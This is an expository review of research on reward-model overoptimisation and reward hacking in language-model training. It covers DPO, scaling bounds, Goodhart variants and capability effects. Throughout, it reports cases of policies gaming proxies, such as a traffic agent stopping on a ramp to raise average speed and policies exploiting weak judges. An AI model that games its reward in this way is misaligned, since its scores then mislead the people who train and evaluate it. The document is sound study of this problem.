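DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it still overoptimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods: IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic loss, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. They tried seven strengths of the penalty β for each method and used GPT-4 to judge how often the summaries were better than the human-written ones.

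As policies moved further from the starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, policies often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest hardly declined at all under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these experiments don't favour either formula.

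Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference data constrains the policy. Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible answers. The data contains only the first two answers, which two labellers ranked in opposite orders. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's relative preference between those two answers hasn't changed. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them meets this condition, but so does one that gives almost all of its probability to the third, unlabelled answer. In a toy version of language generation with a single labelled pair, all three methods shifted probability to sequences outside the data.

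An ordinary reward model is just as unconstrained on answers it has never seen, but its mistakes matter only if the policy produces those answers and is scored on them. In DPO the reward model and the policy are the same network, so a mistaken score for an unseen answer immediately changes how likely that answer is. This may partly explain why offline methods degrade more. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which online methods (which sample new answers during training) and offline methods both overoptimised, but the offline ones degraded more. Differences in data coverage or quality did not convincingly explain the gap.

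Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size and found no discernible relationship between how accurately the implicit reward model ranked held-out pairs and how good the policy's summaries were.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the preference data contains M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, the largest attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

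√(min(log M, K)).

The amount of data and the KL budget, which caps how far the policy can move from its starting point, both limit how much the policy can gain. Increasing one doesn't help while the other is the tighter limit.

They derive this from a simplified model in which each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses independently of the rewards, so its expected reward is the mean. An informed policy can use the comparisons in any way, so the limit applies to every method of training a reward model.

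The first half deals with the KL budget. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen answer varies around the mean like a normal variable. A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity can change when one distribution replaces another at a divergence of K. Applied here, it says that for every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). At K = 8 nats, no policy can improve by more than four standard deviations, even with perfect knowledge of the gold reward. Mroueh (2024) proves the same square-root limit in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* for any rewards with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer.

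The second half deals with the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data reveals nothing about the rest, which are worth only the mean on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of the best answer that is both in the data and relevant to the prompt. There are at most 2pM such answers on average, and the maximum of N normal variables grows only as σ√(2 log N). The same kind of minimisation over t gives

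gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

To show that a policy can get close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. The best of √(2M) answers is worse than the best of 2M, but because the growth is logarithmic, the gain is below the upper limit by a factor of only about √2 when M and K are large.

The proof also helps explain overoptimisation. The ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data, so an answer the data gives no information about gets the mean. On average, a policy optimised against this proxy gets exactly as much gold reward as proxy reward. Its gain levels off once the data provides no further information, but it never falls. Trained reward models instead give unfamiliar answers whatever score their weights happen to produce. The formula therefore accounts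 for the ceiling on improvement, while the decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from the difference between trained reward models and the ideal one.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that it had labelled. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters wrote the answers. For each proxy, the team sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n for values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tested an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights the same answers by the exponential of their scores, without training a policy.

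They then fitted four growth curves to the peaks, each with a free constant and slope. The table gives R², the share of the variation each curve explains, for four of the ten settings. In the noisy settings, labels were sampled at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, and about a third of them differed from the gold model's actual preference.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
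|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate √(log M) from log M. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but did not distinguish the curves for the smallest. The strongest argument for √(log M) is therefore the proof, and the experiment mainly confirms that returns to data diminish very quickly.

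Between the smallest and largest datasets, M grew 500-fold, but the square root of log M grew only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the largest dataset would add less than 3%, and a further increase of about 40% would take 90 billion comparisons. These figures assume that every labelled answer is relevant to every prompt. If only 1% are relevant to a given prompt, the upper limit rises by about 84% over the same range, because the dataset is effectively much smaller and the curve is steeper for small datasets.

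Relevance also affects how well the experiment matches the theory. Best-of-8,192 uses only about 8 nats, while log M for the largest dataset is 12.6. If every answer were relevant, the formula would predict that extra data stops helping after about 3,000 comparisons, because K is then smaller than log M. The gains continued well beyond that point, so either only a small share of the data (about 1% or less) is relevant to any one prompt, or real reward models learn less from each comparison than the upper limit allows. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Their curve may partly measure the benefit of more varied prompts.

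The formula suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the dataset size. A team that squares the size of its dataset, which takes an enormous labelling effort, can therefore move its policy only about twice as many nats.

### A model as the standard

In all the experiments with a gold reward model, the proxies were learning to imitate another neural network. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies on the same architecture, and they caution that reward models' scores correlate substantially with one another. Mistakes that the proxy and the gold model share don't count as mistakes, so the measured gap between them probably understates the gap between a proxy and people. The riddle about holes is a small example. With 30,000 samples, the winning answer was a pothole, and it counted as an improvement because the gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it had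 given the sponge.

People also often disagree about labels, whereas the labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model were always consistent. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which, with 25% label noise, a realistic level, best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16, or less than 2 nats. Khalaf and colleagues also included 25% noise when they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, and some of their runs showed the same rise and fall. Their gold standard was still a model, though it was trained on human preferences and so is closer to human judgement.

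The proxy reward models were also trained only on the starting policy's answers and were not updated as the policy changed. Developers who collect new labels during training can correct some of a reward model's errors as training exposes them, but Gao and colleagues measured optimisation without this correction. They also considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

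## What must hold for errors to stay small as the policy changes?

Overoptimisation curves show where the gold reward peaked in particular experiments. To rule out a decline in advance, a developer needs conditions on the reward model, the preference data and the policy. Mathematical results give several such conditions, and the simplest result has a two-line proof.

### A bound from probability ratios

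Put the proxy reward and the gold reward on the same scale from 0 to 1, and let the scoring error on an output be the absolute difference between them. Suppose the trained policy makes no output more than C times as likely as it is in the preference data. Then

average error under the policy ≤ C × average error in the data.

Each average is a sum over outputs of probability times error. Errors are never negative, so if no output's probability rises by more than a factor of C, the sum rises by at most a factor of C.

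For best-of-n, C is at most n, provided the data came from the starting policy. An output can win only if it is among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability of drawing it in a single sample. If the average error in the data is 0.02, the average error on the winners of best-of-4 is at most 0.08. For best-of-64 the bound is 1.28, which is uninformative because errors on this scale cannot exceed 1.

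How close a policy comes to this worst case depends on where the reward model's errors are. Suppose one worthless kind of answer makes up 2% of the data and the reward model gives it a perfect score, while scoring everything else correctly. The average error is 0.02. Best-of-4 picks the worthless answer 7.8% of the time, close to the worst case of 8%, and best-of-64 picks it 73% of the time. If instead every score is off by 0.02, the average error stays at 0.02 for any n. If the 2% are excellent answers that the reward model scores at zero, best-of-n almost never picks them, so the average error shrinks as n grows, though the policy misses its best answers.

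The ratio also has a ceiling, because an output that starts with probability ε can become at most 1/ε times as likely, however many samples best-of-n draws. Beirami and colleagues prove the related result that, when n is large, the usual formula for KL divergence overstates the true value by at least about log(nε), where ε is the starting probability of the top-scoring output.

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy reweights outputs by e^(r/β), so C is at most e^(1/β) on this scale. An error of 0.02 can then grow to at most 0.15 when β is 0.5, but when β is 0.1 the bound is again too loose to be useful.

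C cannot be inferred from a trained policy's KL divergence. If 1% of the policy's outputs are of a kind that used to appear once in a billion, C is 10 million, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. That 1% adds at most 0.01 to the average error if scores lie between 0 and 1, but it can add any amount if scores are unbounded.

### Small errors and large regret

Regret is the gold reward of the best possible policy minus that of the trained one. If a policy always gives the output that the reward model scores highest, its regret is at most the model's error on that output plus its error on the best output. If every possible output has a probability of at least q in the data and the average error is E, those two errors add up to at most E/q, so a sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees low regret.

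For ten equally common outputs and an average error of 0.02, regret is at most 0.2. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^470 100-token answers. Some must have a probability below 10^−470, so no achievable accuracy makes the guarantee useful.

The same reasoning shows how a reward model with a tiny average error can produce a bad policy. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a gold reward of 0 but the reward model scores it 1, while every other answer has a gold reward of 0.2 and is scored correctly. The average error is 0.001. With a KL penalty of 0.5, the optimal policy gives the worthless answer about 0.5% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, it gives that answer 75% of the time, and the average gold reward falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

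### Coverage and pessimism

These bounds treat every output as unrelated to every other, but reward models score answers by features that many answers share. Data about one answer can therefore help the model score another, and whether errors stay small depends on which features the data covers.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the numbers in a language model's hidden representation. Only the weights are learned from the preference data. A comparison gives information about a feature's weight only if the two answers differ in that feature. If the answers in every pair are equally truthful but differ in length, the data can determine the weight on length but not the weight on truthfulness. More comparisons of the same kind won't help if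 the policy's answers start to vary in truthfulness.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to score policies pessimistically. Their method considers every set of weights that fits the data reasonably well and gives each policy the lowest score that any of those weights would give it. The result has the form

pessimistic score = estimated score − (statistical uncertainty) × (lack of coverage).

With M comparisons, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to √(d/M). The last factor is large when the policy's answers have features that seldom differed between the compared answers.

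Suppose the estimated reward is 0.7 ± 0.05 for a familiar answer and 0.9 ± 0.6 for an unfamiliar one. A policy that maximises the estimate picks the unfamiliar answer, while a pessimistic policy compares the lower bounds, 0.65 and 0.3, and picks the familiar one.

Pessimism reduces how much the data has to cover. An ordinary optimised policy can fail if a single poorly covered answer scores too high, whereas the limit on the pessimistic policy's regret depends only on how well the data covers the best policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the ordinary method's expected regret is at least 0.1 however much data it gets, while the pessimistic method's regret falls in proportion to 1/√M. However, pessimism also rejects good answers that the data doesn't cover, so it keeps a policy within the reward model's range without extending that range.

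The exact method does not carry over to neural networks whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty works as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near outputs that the data covers. The substitute is very rough because it penalises a move in a well-covered direction as much as an equally large move in an uncovered one. That may be part of the reason the penalty worked no better than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

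### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, and Gao and colleagues apply them to reward models.

- Regressional: the proxy contains noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: selection leads to unusual outputs, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
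- Causal: optimisation changes something that accompanied quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- Adversarial: an agent with other goals breaks the relationship, for example a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model.

For the regressional kind, with independent noise and normal distributions, Gao and colleagues give the expected gold reward of an output with proxy score s as

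m + (s − m − z) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)),

where m is the average gold reward and z the average noise. The fraction is positive whenever gold rewards vary at all, so a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold reward. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the gold reward, the fraction is one fifth, and 5 extra points of proxy reward bring 1 extra point of gold reward on average. The decline in their experiments therefore requires noise with a different distribution or another mechanism.

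*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional effects are easier to correct, because a developer who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them by the right fraction. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the scores and the quality they are meant to measure changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. In these terms, the weak form of the claim about reward models is that their errors are mostly regressional within the capability range.

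### Rare but enormous errors

Noise that is independent of the gold reward can reverse the gains from optimisation if it includes rare, very large errors. Suppose gold rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except that one answer in 1,000, chosen at random, gets 100 extra points. The top 10% of answers by proxy score have an average gold reward of about 1.7, and the top 1% about 2.4. The top 0.1% consists entirely of answers that got the extra points, and their average gold reward is 0.

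*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result for heavy-tailed errors, whose large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. If the policy raises their frequency to one in 1,000, its average proxy reward rises by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the original policy. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in a million gives the same gain with about 0.00003 nats. If the tail were exponential, the same gain would require about 1 nat at either threshold.

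A heavy tail therefore allows policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily low KL divergence from the original policy. Nearly all their outputs are the same as the original policy's, so if the gold reward has no heavy tail, its average can't rise appreciably. Such policies exist under any KL penalty, though Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will usually find them. Capping the reward removes this problem but creates another when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

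Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper bound. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, scores are noisy for answers within one standard deviation of average quality and exact for all others, so high scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues put the resulting gold reward at 0, but it approaches 1 standard deviation above average, because better middling answers need smaller errors to reach a high score. With either value, further optimisation stops raising the gold reward.

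They also tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Scores for random token strings and for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one test of Starling on random strings was ambiguous. An automated search for token sequences that Starling overrated found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. But the chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model, while its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

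This is mild evidence that the errors are light-tailed. The tests covered two fairly small models, searched only a tiny share of possible sequences, and measured scores because the errors themselves were unknown. If the result holds more widely, heavy tails don't explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors are not independent of answer quality, so whatever produces a large positive error may also make an answer worse.

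*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal or harmful to it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this line of work to errors that are not independent of the goal.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

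A stricter standard would require that optimising the proxy can never do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if it and the gold reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the gold reward gives one point for each. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

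Language models sample their outputs at random, which makes the standard almost impossible to meet. Suppose three answers have gold rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, so the proxy ranks them perfectly. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time has a higher expected gold reward than one that always gives the middle answer (0.55 against 0.50), but a lower expected proxy reward (0.55 against 0.60).

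Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the gold reward does or is useless because it rates them all equally. The same holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. But for any finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the gold reward always exists, so they recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

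They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, since it counts a reversal of any size, even one that training would never encounter. In the example above, full optimisation still ends at the best answer. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a test closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the gold reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if the optimised policy earns less gold reward than the starting one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. A policy can be far past its peak gold reward and still pass, as long as it earns more than the starting policy.

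### Accuracy and the spread of scores

A reward model can rank all of the policy's own outputs correctly and still be a poor one to train against. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that score above the policy's average, so it changes the policy slowly when all the likely outputs have nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across outputs sampled from the policy. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

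Their main experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the UltraFeedback dataset, and a strong reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies on different mixtures of outputs from the policy and from UltraFeedback. They also made a flattened copy of the gold reward, which kept its rankings but reduced the differences between scores. The table shows five of the seven rewards, normalised to the same scale.

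| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on both equally | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. Over longer runs, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

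After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only seven rewards, and the negative one is due in large part to the reward that was artificially flattened. Variance alone can also mislead. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match.

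A reward model's scores can have low variance and still be mostly right within the capability range, but low variance means that correct scores may not be enough to train a better policy. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Errors of the same size can also affect training very differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses a simplified policy in which the pressure to raise an output's probability equals its current probability times how far its score exceeds the policy's average score. A common output with a fairly good score can therefore gain probability much faster than a rare output with an excellent score.

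Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and every other answer is worth −1. The average reward is then about −0.64, and training initially pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer about 175 times as strongly as towards the best one. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and can stay stuck there arbitrarily long. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 would help, because the policy would then move straight towards the best answer.

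Errors are usually harmless if the wrong score for an output is still below the policy's average score, because training then makes that output less likely. Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces are harmless too, but only for a while. The proof covers only outputs whose starting probability is below a threshold, which falls exponentially with training time. This fits the experiments in which the gold reward first rises and then falls.

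Harmful errors include giving a bad output a top score. Giving a bad output a middling score is also harmful if that output is common, because the policy can get stuck on it.

The paper tests this on instructions with two constraints. When a small Qwen model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could lead it to learn both. This matched the theory, but giving half the reward for each sometimes worked better despite a similar imbalance.

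The same paper proposes a version of accuracy that does not count a ranking mistake if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. Across four language models, each trained against 13 reward models, this version usually predicted the gains in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so no known version of accuracy reliably identifies the best reward model for training.

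### A checklist

Developers can check most of the conditions below, at least roughly, on outputs they have already sampled. The conditions they cannot check mostly concern outputs that are too rare to appear in a sample but become common under stronger optimisation.

| Condition | Measurable in practice? | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The average error on the data is small | Yes, for comparisons | Agreement with labels on held-out pairs |
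| No output becomes much more likely than in the data | Yes for best-of-n; only partly for a trained policy | The limit n, or probability ratios for sampled outputs, which can miss the largest ratio |
| The compared answers differ in the features that the policy will change | Partly | Coverage of the reward model's current features, but not of features the policy has yet to vary |
| Errors have no heavy tail | No | The tail of the scores, which is only indirect evidence |
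| Errors do not depend on quality | Only with new labels | Gold labels for the highest-scoring outputs |
| Scores vary enough across the policy's outputs | Yes | The variance of scores on a fresh sample |
| Common bad outputs score below the policy's average | Only with new labels | Gold labels for a sample of outputs with above-average scores |
| The policy does not manipulate the reward model | No | Known forms of manipulation, but not new ones |

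## Does a more capable policy exploit its reward model more?

The bounds above limit how far a policy's outputs can move, whatever the policy's ability. A stronger policy can score highly by answering well, so it has less to gain from the reward model's mistakes, but it may also find mistakes that a weaker policy would never come across. Experiments have found that stronger policies exploit the reward model more in some cases and less in others.

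### Two language models and nine simulated tasks

Gao and colleagues also compared their 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters, optimising both against a 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. But both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

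Gao and colleagues found it counterintuitive that the larger policy did not overoptimise the reward model sooner. After the same number of training steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy even had the lower KL divergence from its starting point. They suggest that this kind of training mainly reweights what the starting policy already produces, and that extra parameters only make the starting policy better at imitating the human-written examples. A larger policy would then start with better answers but be no more likely to find flaws in the reward model. However, they compared only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, so they could easily have missed a trend.

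Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that more capable agents often earned less true reward. They trained agents to control traffic, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, give insulin to a patient with diabetes, and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks by hand, and varied the size of the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude. With five of the nine proxies, agents with larger networks earned less true reward. With four of those five, true reward fell abruptly because beyond a certain size the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change a phase transition.

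In one traffic task, the true goal is a short average commute and the proxy is a high average speed. The agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. For example, if there are 20 other cars and the agent's car merges, all 21 might average 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 might average 30, which raises the mean over all 21 to 28.6. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

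Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three types. In the few cases they tested, proxies that gave the right goals the wrong weights usually did no harm, but proxies that measured something other than those goals usually did.

| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same goal, or a goal left out | 4 | 3 | 2 |
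| Right measure, but over too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exception in the second row is a Riverraid proxy that rewards the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. Their true score rose as well because the best way to raise the proxy also served the real goal.

The answer also depends on how capability is measured. With the Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth flying, true reward did not fall as networks got larger, but with longer training it rose and then fell. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the agent's true reward and left its proxy reward about the same. Ordinary checks would have given little warning of these failures, because the proxy and true reward were strongly correlated in most of the tasks.

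### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

Pan and colleagues' agents learned from scratch, so network size determined which strategies they could find. Gao and colleagues' two policies started as pretrained language models fine-tuned on the same kind of demonstrations, and either could write almost any short answer. The reward flaws also differed, because a hand-written proxy can have one large loophole that only a skilled enough agent can use, while a learned reward model has many errors of different sizes, and a small policy can probably find plenty of them.

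Another difference is that Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the initial policy, while Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, however far each had moved. If greater capability lets a policy move further in the same training run, only Pan and colleagues' comparison would show it.

These differences suggest that size matters most when there is a high-scoring strategy that only the larger policy can carry out. Such strategies may be rare in single answers to everyday instructions and more common in long tasks where each action changes the next situation.

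Later results with larger language models are mostly similar to Gao and colleagues'. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using a weak language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check their medical answers against a list of criteria. A panel of three much stronger models then rechecked the answers and gave the larger policies higher scores. But as training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

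*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger policies hacked less on safety questions about images, though the choice of reward also had a large effect. A 32-billion-parameter policy trained only on outcomes still had a "worse rate" of 54.9%, which fell to 26.4% with a reward that also took the answer into account.

Reasoning may speed up exploitation. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a test with a deliberately hackable reward. Policies that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner than those that did not, but both kinds ended close to the maximum. With an ordinary reward model, the differences were mixed. The reasoning policy used fewer bullet lists and produced more "engagement bait", but did not clearly pad its answers more.

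### Accurate judges and useful judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of both the policy and the reward model in the same set of experiments. Each reward model, which they call a judge, is a generative model that reads two stories and names the better one.

The team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit to predict which story got more votes, and used it as the gold standard. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to label nearly 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and trained judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels. At each size they trained one judge that gives its verdict immediately and one that writes out its reasoning first.

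The team then used these judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories per prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. The team discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out and trained the policy on the rest with DPO. The judge stayed fixed throughout. Every ten steps, the gold model compared the policy's stories with those of other policies, which gave each version an Elo rating.

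Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size on fixed pairs of human-written stories, but the answer-only judges usually produced the better policy when used in training. The table shows the answer-only judges' lead in peak gold rating for each combination tested with both kinds of judge.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
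| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge leads in seven of the eight rows, and its average lead across all eight is 126 points. At that gap, the gold model would prefer the better policy's story about 67% of the time. Only five of the intervals are entirely above zero, and none of the intervals include variation between training runs, because the team trained each policy once.

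A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy, even among judges of the same kind. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was right on 79.2% of a fixed set of pairs after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they err on different pairs. An accurate scalar reward model can also train a policy poorly if its rewards have low variance. These judges return only a choice, not a score, so the nearest equivalent is a judge whose inconsistent verdicts leave few usable pairs.

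With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies also reached their best gold rating sooner. The policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the roughly 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues had expected this pattern but did not find it. The largest policy still had the highest peak, so its extra capability was a disadvantage only if training continued too long. Under the answer-only judge, larger policies earned higher gold ratings.

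Making an answer-only judge larger helped even when it was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak gold rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. But among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451).

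For the same total number of parameters, pairing a larger policy with a smaller judge worked better than the reverse only with answer-only judges, the kind that held up under training. Averaged over each run's five best versions, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge scored 1,645, against 1,513 when the sizes were swapped. With reasoning judges, the larger policy scored 1,402 and the smaller one 1,488.

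These results depend heavily on the gold model, which is an answer-only judge from the same family of language models. The gold model and the other answer-only judges may share preferences that have little to do with good writing. A different, much larger model from that family compared the best stories from two of the settings and preferred those from the answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the answer-only judge opened with the same line, yet the gold model rated that policy highly.

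The experiment also doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the training method may account for the difference. The results better support the claim that accuracy on fixed pairs is not enough to choose a judge for training.

### When the judge and the policy improve together

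Developers can build each new reward model on a stronger language model, so the reward model can improve as the policy does. In maths, *Confidence as a Reward* found a correlation of 0.83 between the ability to solve problems and the ability to judge solutions, which suggests that the two improve together.

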